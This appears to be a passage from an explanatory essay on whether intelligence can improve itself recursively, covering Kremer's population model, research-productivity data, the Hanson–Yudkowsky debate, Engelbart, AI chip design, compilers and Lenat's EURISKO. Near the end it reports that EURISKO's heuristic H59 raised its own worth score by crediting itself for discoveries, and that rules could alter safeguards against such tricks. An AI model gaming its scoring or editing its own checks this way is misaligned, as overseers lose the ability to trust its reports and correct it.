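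Genes may not adapt to cultural change. Heyes looked for cases in which selection had turned a culturally learned way of thinking into an instinct, so that children needed less experience to develop it, and found no evidence of any. She suggests that languages, rituals and techniques change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. Large heads also make birth dangerous, which limits brain size. Muthukrishna and colleagues propose that as human brains approached this limit, knowledge kept growing because people divided it among specialists, set up formal schooling and had their first children later.

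## Population and the world economy

The world had perhaps 4 million people at the end of the last ice age and has about 8 billion now. Their brains are much the same, but they make discoveries far faster. Yudkowsky's definition concerns the intelligence of the improver, so by that definition humanity has two thousand times as many improvers as it did then, but none of them is better. If the improver is civilisation as a whole, however, it has become far more able, largely because its discoveries allowed it to feed more people.

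We can write the improver's ability as the number of people multiplied by what each contributes. In the simple model, the growth curve is the same whichever of the two rises with the content base, since *b* is above zero either way. The difference matters in practice because extra people help only with work they can divide among themselves, and a new inventor takes about twenty years to grow up.

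### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer worked out what happens when people and ideas increase together. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older theories. Thomas Malthus had argued that population expands until people are too poor for it to expand further. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it, so a population twice as large gets twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The model has four steps:

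1. Output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land, with Y = A · p^α. Because α is below 1, crowding more people onto the same land lowers income per head, which is A · p^(α − 1).
2. Population adjusts until income per head is at the level *ȳ* where births just balance deaths. This gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α)). If land's share of output, 1 − α, is a third, doubling technology lets the land support eight times as many people.
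3. Each person produces ideas at the same rate *g*, so technology grows at a percentage rate of g · p.
4. By step 2, the percentage growth rate of population is 1/(1 − α) times that of technology, or g · p/(1 − α).

Doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic. If land's share of output is one third, technology follows dA/dt ∝ A^4. The exponent is the sum of *a* = 1, because new ideas build on earlier ones, and *b* = 3, because better technology can feed a larger population, which includes more inventors.

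Kremer compared this with estimates of world population over a million years, some of which are below.

| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

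Across the 37 periods in his series, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires.

Kremer also had to rule out a weak process with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, in which technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect, since this would produce the same population history. Technology had doubled since the Second World War, and with an exponent of 4 that should have made its growth rate eight times as high, but no such increase occurred. He conceded that the exponent might have been about 4 until recently and then fallen below 1, but he thought this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

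### Regions cut off by the sea

Some of Kremer's evidence comes from geography. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in the separated regions had similar technology but could no longer learn from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
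|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

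This is striking for such a crude model, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate and in the wild plants and animals suitable for farming. The model predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas. The Tasmanian case is also disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology that found Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including clothes and canoes.

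The same paper describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. Over the generations, the planes flew further only when each participant had a single person to learn from. Seeing more examples may have overwhelmed people's memories and made it harder to copy the best design. By contrast, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. A larger population probably produces more ideas, but it benefits from them only if people can find and learn the good ones, as in the experiment with sorting methods.

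### Fewer children

If the simple model held forever, population would become infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a similar curve, presumably as a joke, and calculated that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Kremer explained why the feedback loop between population and technology would weaken. Population can grow only so fast, so income per person rises once technology advances quickly enough. Higher incomes lead to more surviving children in poor societies, but in rich ones people have fewer children because parents' time is worth more and children need a longer education. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020.

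Since then, discoveries have raised the number of improvers mainly in other ways. A richer society can feed and educate its people better and employ more of them in research. Kremer allowed that research productivity might rise with income, which would also make each person a better improver. But the share of people working in research cannot exceed 100%, and in Jones's equation steady growth requires ever more researchers.

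### Newer tests of the model

Kremer's equation has no random element. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a version in which random shocks accumulate, so that an epidemic, for example, might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found that each time output doubled, its growth rate rose by about 46%. This is less than in Kremer's equation, where the growth rate doubles, but any fixed percentage increase per doubling produces hyperbolic growth. Extrapolating the fitted model gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite.

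Roodman did not expect this to happen. He took it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and that output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He argued on theoretical grounds that steady growth almost never occurs if people, capital, skills and technology all depend on output. He simulated two economies that differed only in their starting capital, skill and technology, with 0.03117 units of each in one and 0.03107 in the other. One exploded in about 1800, while the other never escaped poverty. Economists get steady growth from such models by assuming that something outside the model grows steadily. Yet American income per head has grown by a remarkably steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman had no simple theory for why.

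All these tests suffer from unreliable data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence that growth accelerated before the modern era, and concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. In a comment under his post, a critic accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but noted that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. A series of separate jumps also has more adjustable parameters than one smooth curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems fair, since growth has certainly accelerated recently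 but it is unclear whether this continued a trend thousands of years old.

Archaeologists can try to avoid the old guesses about population by counting radiocarbon dates, since more people leave more remains. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) did this for eight regions over the last 15,000 years. In nearly every period of expansion, among hunters as well as farmers, growth sped up as population rose and then slowed as people competed for resources. These waves lasted 365 years on average. But the method makes this pattern easy to find, because Lima and colleagues smoothed the data over 200 years and fitted each unbroken stretch of growth separately, and any smooth curve that climbs from a low point to a high one will steepen and then flatten. If the waves are real, they support Kremer's feedback over a few centuries at a time,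 but they look more like repeated bursts of growth that stalled than one long acceleration.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Records of modern research are better, and they show that much of its progress has come from adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's article on an earlier version of the paper, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), gives the fall in chip researchers' productivity as about 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

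Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across industries, products and firms. According to *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, research effort in the American economy as a whole has grown 23-fold since 1930, while economic growth has been constant at best. FORRT's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* lists one replication, in which Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found similar declines in research productivity in China and Germany.

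The estimate for the whole American economy corresponds, as Roodman notes, to a β of about 3.1 in Jones's equation, and therefore to *a* = −2.1. Each time technology doubles, maintaining the same percentage growth takes 8.6 times as many researchers. With this β, the main prediction of Kremer's model, hyperbolic growth, depends heavily on land's share of output, *s*. If research rises in proportion to population, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^(1 − sβ). When *s* is a third, the exponent is −0.03, so growth is almost exactly exponential. Kremer also considered an economy that reinvests part of its output in capital, where land's share might be only a tenth. The exponent is then 0.69, and growth is hyperbolic again. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without stopping the feedback loop. But the estimate of β comes from the United States between 1930 and 2015,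 and there is no particular reason to think β was the same in early farming societies.

Several economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that American firms now get more patents for each unit of research than they used to. When a firm patents more, its productivity still rises by about as much as before, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. These replies depend on patents being a fair measure of ideas, which is doubtful if firms now patent smaller advances. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, question the exponential trend. They find that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages,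 which would mean a total exponent of about zero.

Ekerdt and Wu (2025), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, suggest that as the number of improvers, in this case researchers, has grown, their average ability has fallen. If the people best suited to research enter it first, expanding the profession brings in less able researchers. This would explain part of the measured decline in research productivity, and that part should end when research stops taking a growing share of the workforce.

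Research effort grew very fast under all these explanations, so growth over the last century did not come from a constant improver, nor does it show that individual improvers were getting much better at finding ideas.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson sees the same history as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), he divided two million years of world output into three such periods, or modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each mode, and about a hundred times faster than in the mode before. He later estimated the doubling times at roughly 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry.

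If the pattern continues, another jump is due. Hanson (1998) suggested in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email announcing the paper, that within about 50 years the economy might enter a mode with a doubling time of between one month and four years. According to the paper's abstract, the record only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. Caution is appropriate because there have been only two jumps between these modes.

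Roodman points out that a series of exponentials can add up to faster-than-exponential growth. Growth by a factor of a few hundred is about eight doublings, which take 120 years at 15 years each. If every mode is a hundred times faster than the last, the next mode takes a little over a year, the one after that takes about four days, and infinitely many modes would fit into less than 122 years. Hanson forecast only the next mode.

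Hanson objects to Yudkowsky's distinction because the economy already improves its own means of improvement. People use tools to make better tools, schools train the next generation of teachers, and firms find better ways to organise research. Such loops have existed for thousands of years, yet growth has stayed close to exponential for long periods. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also argued that it is too easy to invent an abstraction that makes a future event look unlike anything before it. He thought we should first test new abstractions on familiar cases, where we know enough to spot errors. Economists have at least tested their theories of growth against real economies.

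The distinction between weak and strong processes does not fit the economy very well, because the economy is weak if we count brains and strong if we count civilisation. Hanson's modes describe when growth sped up, but do not explain why it sped up by a factor of 100 rather than 2 or 10,000.

*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, similarly argues that engineers' DNA may have stayed the same for a century, but their culture, machines and software have changed. It quotes Bo Dahlbom's remark that "you can't do much thinking with your bare brain". On this view, the intelligence explosion is already under way, and machines will gradually take over more of the work from people.

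### Trends observed with constant minds

Yudkowsky replied with an argument from economics known as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that a pattern in past data may break down when a government changes the conditions that produced it. For example, high inflation had usually gone with low unemployment, but governments could not rely on raising inflation to reduce unemployment, because people came to expect the inflation and changed their behaviour. Yudkowsky argued that trends in the history of technology likewise need not hold once the minds themselves change, because every one of those trends comes from a world in which human brains did the thinking.

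Yudkowsky's example was a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, which the 2013 blog post quotes. Kurzweil had drawn a graph in which computing power kept growing at its historical rate even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why researchers with so much more computing power would keep to a pace set by human engineers. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, he said, one could just as naively suppose that researchers running on the computers would take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after, so that computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

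This calculation ignores the growing number of chip researchers, but the correction is small. If their productivity falls by 6.8% a year, each 18-month doubling takes about 11% more research than the last, which moves the infinity from 36 months to about 40. But for technology in general, with a β of 3.1, each doubling would take 8.6 times as much research as the one before, so researchers whose speed doubled every time would need more than four times as long for each doubling as for the last. The Lucas critique gives a good reason to expect faster minds to break an old trend, but whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Both calculations also assume that only thinking takes time, although researchers have to build factories and run experiments too.

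Hanson replies that his method already assumes the old trend will break. Farming and industry also changed conditions that had been constant for a very long time, and growth sped up roughly a hundredfold each time. He thinks machines able to do human work could well cause the next jump, and he uses the earlier jumps to estimate its size.

Yudkowsky would say that those jumps are a poor guide, because the same kind of brain made all of them. If slow, unchanging brains limited growth, removing that limit could have effects far outside Hanson's range. If the main limits were the number of people, their tools and the time it takes to try things out, better minds would make less difference, and Hanson's comparison is reasonable. Economic history alone cannot settle this, because human brains did the thinking throughout.

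## Computers used to design computers

Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of computers. This falls between Yudkowsky's weakly and strongly self-improving processes. It resembles a weak process because the engineers' brains do not change, but the computers do improve, and they now do some of the work that engineers once did in their heads. How close it is to either kind depends on how much of the work still requires a human brain.

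### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, tried to build a self-improving loop deliberately. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. He recommended starting with programmers, because it is easy to check whether a program works and because his researchers would be programmers themselves. He wanted to give four to six people the job of getting better at that same job, using each tool they built to build the next. Engelbart expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement. If none had appeared after a year, the group could take a more scientific approach.

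Engelbart called this "bootstrapping". Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, describe how his laboratory grew with military funding to about 30 people, who built a program called the On-Line System and used it for their own work. On 9 December 1968 he showed it to a conference in San Francisco, where the audience saw a computer mouse for the first time. Communications of the ACM's *A Difficult, Unforgettable Idea* also lists hypertext, email and videoconferencing among the things he introduced that day.

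Engelbart tried to extend the loop to people outside the laboratory. He volunteered to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, hoping that the network's users would adopt his system and help improve it. Most of them wanted a library, and they already had simpler email programs. One of his managers admitted in 1973 that the centre had often interpreted users' needs in terms of its own software. By then several of the system's main builders had left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, and those who remained were quarrelling about how Engelbart ran the laboratory. The Pentagon's research agency stopped funding the project in 1974, and the institute sold it three years later.

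The Doug Engelbart Institute credits bootstrapping with perhaps more breakthroughs at Engelbart's laboratory than any comparable laboratory has produced before or since. The laboratory was certainly inventive, but there is no similar team that worked without its own tools to compare it with, so we cannot tell how much of its success came from using those tools and how much from talented people with a good idea.

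### Two explanations of why it stalled

Engelbart became a test case in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson imagined a firm that repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools, until it can more or less take over the world. Engelbart never claimed his team could do this, but Hanson thought he had come closer to trying than anyone else. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do for the people who build them, and he had a skilled team for years. Yet the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

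Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to succeed where Engelbart's team had not.

Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that the tools had improved only the visible part of intellectual work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but most of the effort of writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated the effort spent on the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be 2%.

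Hanson had asked Yudkowsky whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the first gain mattered less than whether it led to others. If a gain of 50% leads to one of 10% and then one of 1%, the total is about 67%, and any further gains will be small. A small laboratory also gets most of its technology from elsewhere. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5%.

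These figures are illustrative, since neither man had measured anything. Both explanations predict the disappointing result, but they have different implications for AI. The hidden work of the brain would not limit an AI that could redesign its own thinking, but dependence on the outside world could, if the AI needed other people's chips, electricity and discoveries. The laboratory's history slightly supports Hanson's explanation, because the system ran into trouble when it had to suit people unlike its makers, and others turned the ideas into products that many people wanted. But the project also lost its funding and staff, so it is weak evidence of how far the loop could have gone.

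### Whether Moore's law was already a loop

Moore's law, in the loose form that Yudkowsky used, holds that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Chip engineers already use the faster computers in their work, and *Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes a thought experiment to test how strong this feedback is. In it, Intel's engineers in 2008 either can use only computers from 1998 or receive computers from 2018, sealed so that they cannot learn how the machines were made. Yudkowsky guessed that this would make little difference, and that the next doubling would take 17 or 19 months instead of 18.

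A reader objected that nobody could simulate the chips of 2008 on a machine from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a modest cost, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He did not work at Intel and said he was open to correction. By 2013 he had noted that the largest processors had over two billion transistors, too many for people to arrange without computers. Computers may be necessary for chip design, however, even if faster ones would improve it very little.

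His guess gives a value for *b* in the simple model. Ten years of Moore's law multiplies computing speed by about 100. If engineers with computers a hundred times slower take 19 months instead of 18, then *b* is only about 0.012. Growth with constant engineers is exponential, so *a* is 1, and the feedback raises the total exponent to 1.012. The model reaches infinity, but only after about 185 years.

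### Engineers who run on their own chips

If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they design, each doubling of chip speed would take half as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months.

Yudkowsky also gave a continuous version. Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the amount of time the engineers have experienced, and *s* the speed of computers, starting at 1. He assumed that progress depends on experienced time, and chose units in which

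s = e^y

For human engineers, *y* and *t* are the same, and this is ordinary Moore's law. Engineers who run on the chips experience time at the rate *s*, so

dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, we rewrite it as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrate both sides, which gives

y = −ln(c − t)

where *c* is a constant. If *y* is 0 when *t* is 0, then *c* is 1, and computing speed is s = 1/(1 − t). It becomes infinite at t = 1. One unit of time here is the time that human engineers need to multiply speed by *e*, or about 26 months.

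The two versions give different dates because the engineers in the first wait for a complete doubling before they move to faster chips, while those in the second benefit from each improvement immediately.

| Computing speed | Months with human engineers | Months if engineers upgrade at each doubling | Months if they upgrade continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
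| 8 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 | 180 | 36.0 | 25.9 |

The continuous version of the simple model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The sealed-box experiment now has a very different result. If someone gives these engineers chips from six doublings in the future, they work 64 times as fast, and their progress in calendar time speeds up by the same factor.

Faster engineers would still face the same obstacles. Yudkowsky supposed that human engineers would at some point fail to improve chips for ten years. Programs running at 64 times human speed would also need ten years of their own time to get past that point, which is about 57 days of calendar time.

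### Why this is not a forecast

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes that robots, factories and customers all speed up along with the engineers, and that chips do not run into physical limits. The engineers also become faster but never more intelligent, which leaves out what he considered the most important part. In practice, he expected someone to try improving the engineers' minds. Hanson complained in the comments that the model also omitted the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth theories.

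In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky kept only the qualitative conclusion that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking. He did not expect the curve to be even roughly hyperbolic. He had been asking what would happen "when computers are doing the research" since he was seventeen, but by 2013 he no longer thought Moore's law would play much of a role. He expected larger gains from better algorithms, and thought an AI would rather spread to existing computers than wait for Intel to build another factory.

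The argument still raises a difficulty for Kurzweil's graph. When Yudkowsky questioned him about its unchanging pace, apparently in 2001, Kurzweil replied that machines far more intelligent than people were what would keep Moore's law going. He seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve as fast as the machines became better at improving them.

For this to work, each doubling would have to take twice as much thought as the last. In the figures from Bloom and colleagues, each doubling has taken only about 11% more research than the one before. So the difficulty would have to start rising much faster just as machines took over from people, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. Kurzweil was answering on the spot and, as Yudkowsky notes, may since have changed his mind.

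Yudkowsky also considered minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds, so it would be odd if they still took 18 months to produce the next generation of computers. This argument is persuasive only if most of those 18 months is spent thinking.

### Factories and experiments

Suppose that each doubling requires 12 months of thought and 6 months of building and testing. If the engineers' speed doubles each time but the factory's does not, successive doublings take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and never less than the 6 months the factory needs. Growth speeds up, then settles into an exponential with three times the original rate.

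Fields differ greatly in how much they depend on thought and how much on equipment. Yudkowsky points out that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be more frustrated by the wait for a telescope, whereas mathematicians would get more done. A laboratory that closes at night is probably limited by its researchers' need for sleep rather than by its equipment. If instruments or robots became the main constraint, firms would spend more on improving them, but building them would still take longer than writing a better algorithm. Yudkowsky compares such delays to the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's pile under control.

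Cost is another constraint, because Intel had to spend more on both research and factories for each new generation of chips. It spent about 17% of its sales on research, so doubling its research staff would have been difficult but possible. Yudkowsky thought Intel's decision not to do this suggested that many discoveries have to be made one after another, in which case faster researchers would help more than additional ones. Carl Shulman suggested instead that Intel was waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere. If so, faster engineers at Intel would do little to shorten the wait.

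### AI that designs chips

AI has begun to do some of the engineers' work. In 2021, researchers at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the main blocks of a chip on the silicon. It learns by trial and error from a score for each layout. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months. Google used it to help design its own AI chips.

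Other researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested their own reconstruction of the method and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial software often did better. Google's team objected that Kahng's team had not first trained the reconstruction on other chips and had used far less computing power. The dispute concerns a single step in chip design, so neither team's results show how much AI shortens the whole process.

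By 2026 AI was helping with many more of the steps. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese commentary for investors, reports that AI now takes part in designing, checking and revising circuits, and is cutting design times from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run AI models. The design was ready for the factory in about nine months. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, has announced seven specialised AI agents and plans to make them generally available by the end of the year. The start-up Cognichip claims to reduce design times from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

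The last figure comes from a company's description of its own product. Jalapeño is better evidence because it is an actual chip, but nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Broadcom's experience, or a simpler design, may account for some of the time saved.

Chip companies have a strong incentive to automate more of the design work. Huxiu puts the labour cost of chip design at over $80 billion a year, and says that about 53% of semiconductor firms have trouble hiring engineers who know the most advanced design software. It considers data the main obstacle to automation, because most real designs, and the experience that went into them, stay inside the chip companies. Founders of the AlphaChip project now run Ricursive, a start-up that investors have valued at $4 billion, but chip companies may be reluctant to share their designs with a firm that could become a competitor.

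If AI designs the chips its successors run on, the feedback reaches the improver, and the process is strongly self-improving. But faster design shortens only part of the cycle. If design takes 18 months and making and installing the chips takes another 12, cutting design to 9 months shortens the cycle from 30 months to 21, and eliminating the design stage would still leave 12.

Designing chips faster also does not make transistors smaller. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post thought the bottleneck was getting each new size of circuit to work reliably, after which Intel could gain speed just by reusing the old design. AI would also have to shorten that work, which requires experiments on real silicon, before it could speed up Moore's law much.

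## EURISKO and the self-applied compiler: loops that stopped

An optimising compiler is the most ordinary example of a program that can work on itself. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they do the same job faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on its own source code.

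### One pass and then nothing

Suppose the first copy takes 100 seconds to compile a large program, because its makers built it with a simpler compiler that did no optimising. They use it to compile its own source code, and the new copy does the same job in 60 seconds. This second copy follows the same procedure as the first, only faster, so it turns the same source code into the same instructions. The third copy is therefore identical to the second and also takes 60 seconds, not the 36 seconds that another cut of the same proportion would give. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a test, since a difference between the second and third copies means something has gone wrong.

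A second pass can gain a little if the compiler keeps searching for improvements until it reaches a time limit. The faster copy can search two-thirds further in the same time. If that cuts the running time by another 2%, it falls to 58.8 seconds. The next copy can search only about 2% further and might cut another 0.1%, so the time settles near 58.7 seconds.

The second copy optimises code faster than the first, but no better. If its programmers gave it 50 kinds of optimisation, it will still have 50 after any number of passes. Speed helped Yudkowsky's chip engineers so much only because he assumed they would keep having ideas. A compiler does everything it can within a minute. For any further improvement, a programmer has to invent a fifty-first kind of optimisation, which speeds up the compiler one more time.

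### Rules that rewrite rules

A better improver would need new ways of finding improvements. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began trying to build one in 1976. His doctoral thesis that year had described a program called AM, which explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail. One was to give a function of two inputs the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.

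AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and two hundred heuristics. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports that in an hour-long run AM defined two hundred new concepts, about half of them reasonable, including prime numbers. But AM's heuristics suited set theory, and as it moved into other subjects it produced more concepts like numbers that are both odd and even.

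Lenat designed EURISKO to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. He explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored everything in "units", records divided into named slots. Numbers, weapons and heuristics all had this format, so a heuristic could change another heuristic, or itself, the same way it changed anything else. The program took the most promising task from a list and ran the relevant heuristics, which could create new units, fill in slots or add further tasks. In Yudkowsky's terms, the heuristics belonged to the content base and also made up much of the improver.

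Each unit had a worth score from 0 to 1,000. An energy gun in a war game, for example, started at 500. In simulated battles, ships could carry enough armour to be immune to the gun, so ships that relied on it lost, and its score fell to 100. A separate score measured how useful the unit had been to the program, including how much computer time it had wasted and whether changes to it had led to anything.

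Lenat gave an example of heuristics changing another heuristic. One called H12 had often succeeded, which triggered a second heuristic for generalising anything with such a record. H12 applied only when several conditions, joined by AND, all held. A third heuristic replaced the AND with OR. The new version passed the first test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. The program deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were probably too broad, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of another rule.

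A heuristic could also improve on itself. One recommended looking for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes slow. This heuristic was sometimes slow, so the program applied it to itself. One of the results recommended *extreme* specialisations of anything that was usually slow.

These are real cases of feedback to the improver, but the gains were small. The lesson from H12 mainly helped the program avoid one kind of bad change.

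### Fleets and chips

EURISKO is best known for winning tournaments of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the designs largely decided the battles. Lenat, who had never played, added 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to what most players would bring. The program varied the designs, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. The most general was that the best value for almost any feature was close to the extreme, but not quite at it.

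EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical battle, an enemy fleet of 20 large ships destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of its own. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships.

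The later contests are better evidence of self-improvement than the first. Many of the old designs had become illegal or useless, but the "nearly extreme" rule still worked. When the organisers announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days before a regional tournament, the program produced a winning fleet in two days, compared with a month of overnight runs for the first fleet. But nobody ran the program without the rules it had discovered for comparison, and a rule that speeds up fleet design might not speed up the discovery of more rules.

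The other success was in chip design. James Gibbons, an engineer at Stanford, was making experimental chips with several layers of circuits, and EURISKO searched for new devices by arranging small tiles of metal, insulator and semiconductor. Lenat and colleagues report that an unguided search produced a design every 0.9 seconds, and about one in 10,000 was valuable. With a hundred heuristics guiding the search, each design took 30 seconds, but one in ten was valuable. This cut the time needed to find a valuable device from two and a half hours to five minutes. These figures are rough, since the same article elsewhere gives a success rate below one in a billion for unguided search.

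Six of the first twelve guided designs were exceptionally valuable, all because of a heuristic that made devices more symmetrical. One of the six computed two logical functions at once, and Gibbons built working copies of it in April 1982. He had already invented another of them. The heuristics clearly made the search more productive, but the symmetry heuristic was already among the program's general heuristics when it began chip design, so its success does not show that rules discovered during the work led to better rules.

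### Bugs and stolen credit

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found two hundred interesting ones, including eleven valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as units so that the program could improve it, but every attempt introduced bugs. In chip design, another change the program made to its own code led it to report wrongly that a device was a flip-flop, a circuit that can store one bit. The device would have been a flip-flop only if someone had given it a half twist and joined its ends, like a Möbius strip. The altered code no longer checked properly where a device ended, and treated its left edge, upside down, as the neighbour of its right edge.

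The scores could go wrong too. A heuristic called H59 reached a worth of 999 soon after the program created it. Lenat eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard against them. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not alter it, a precaution that also matters for modern agents that rewrite their own code.

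Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the program had written. The program had written this one too, and happened to delete it among the first.

### Why the gains ran out

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown argue that AM's success depended on how the program represented concepts, and that learning new heuristics turned out to be much harder than Lenat had expected.

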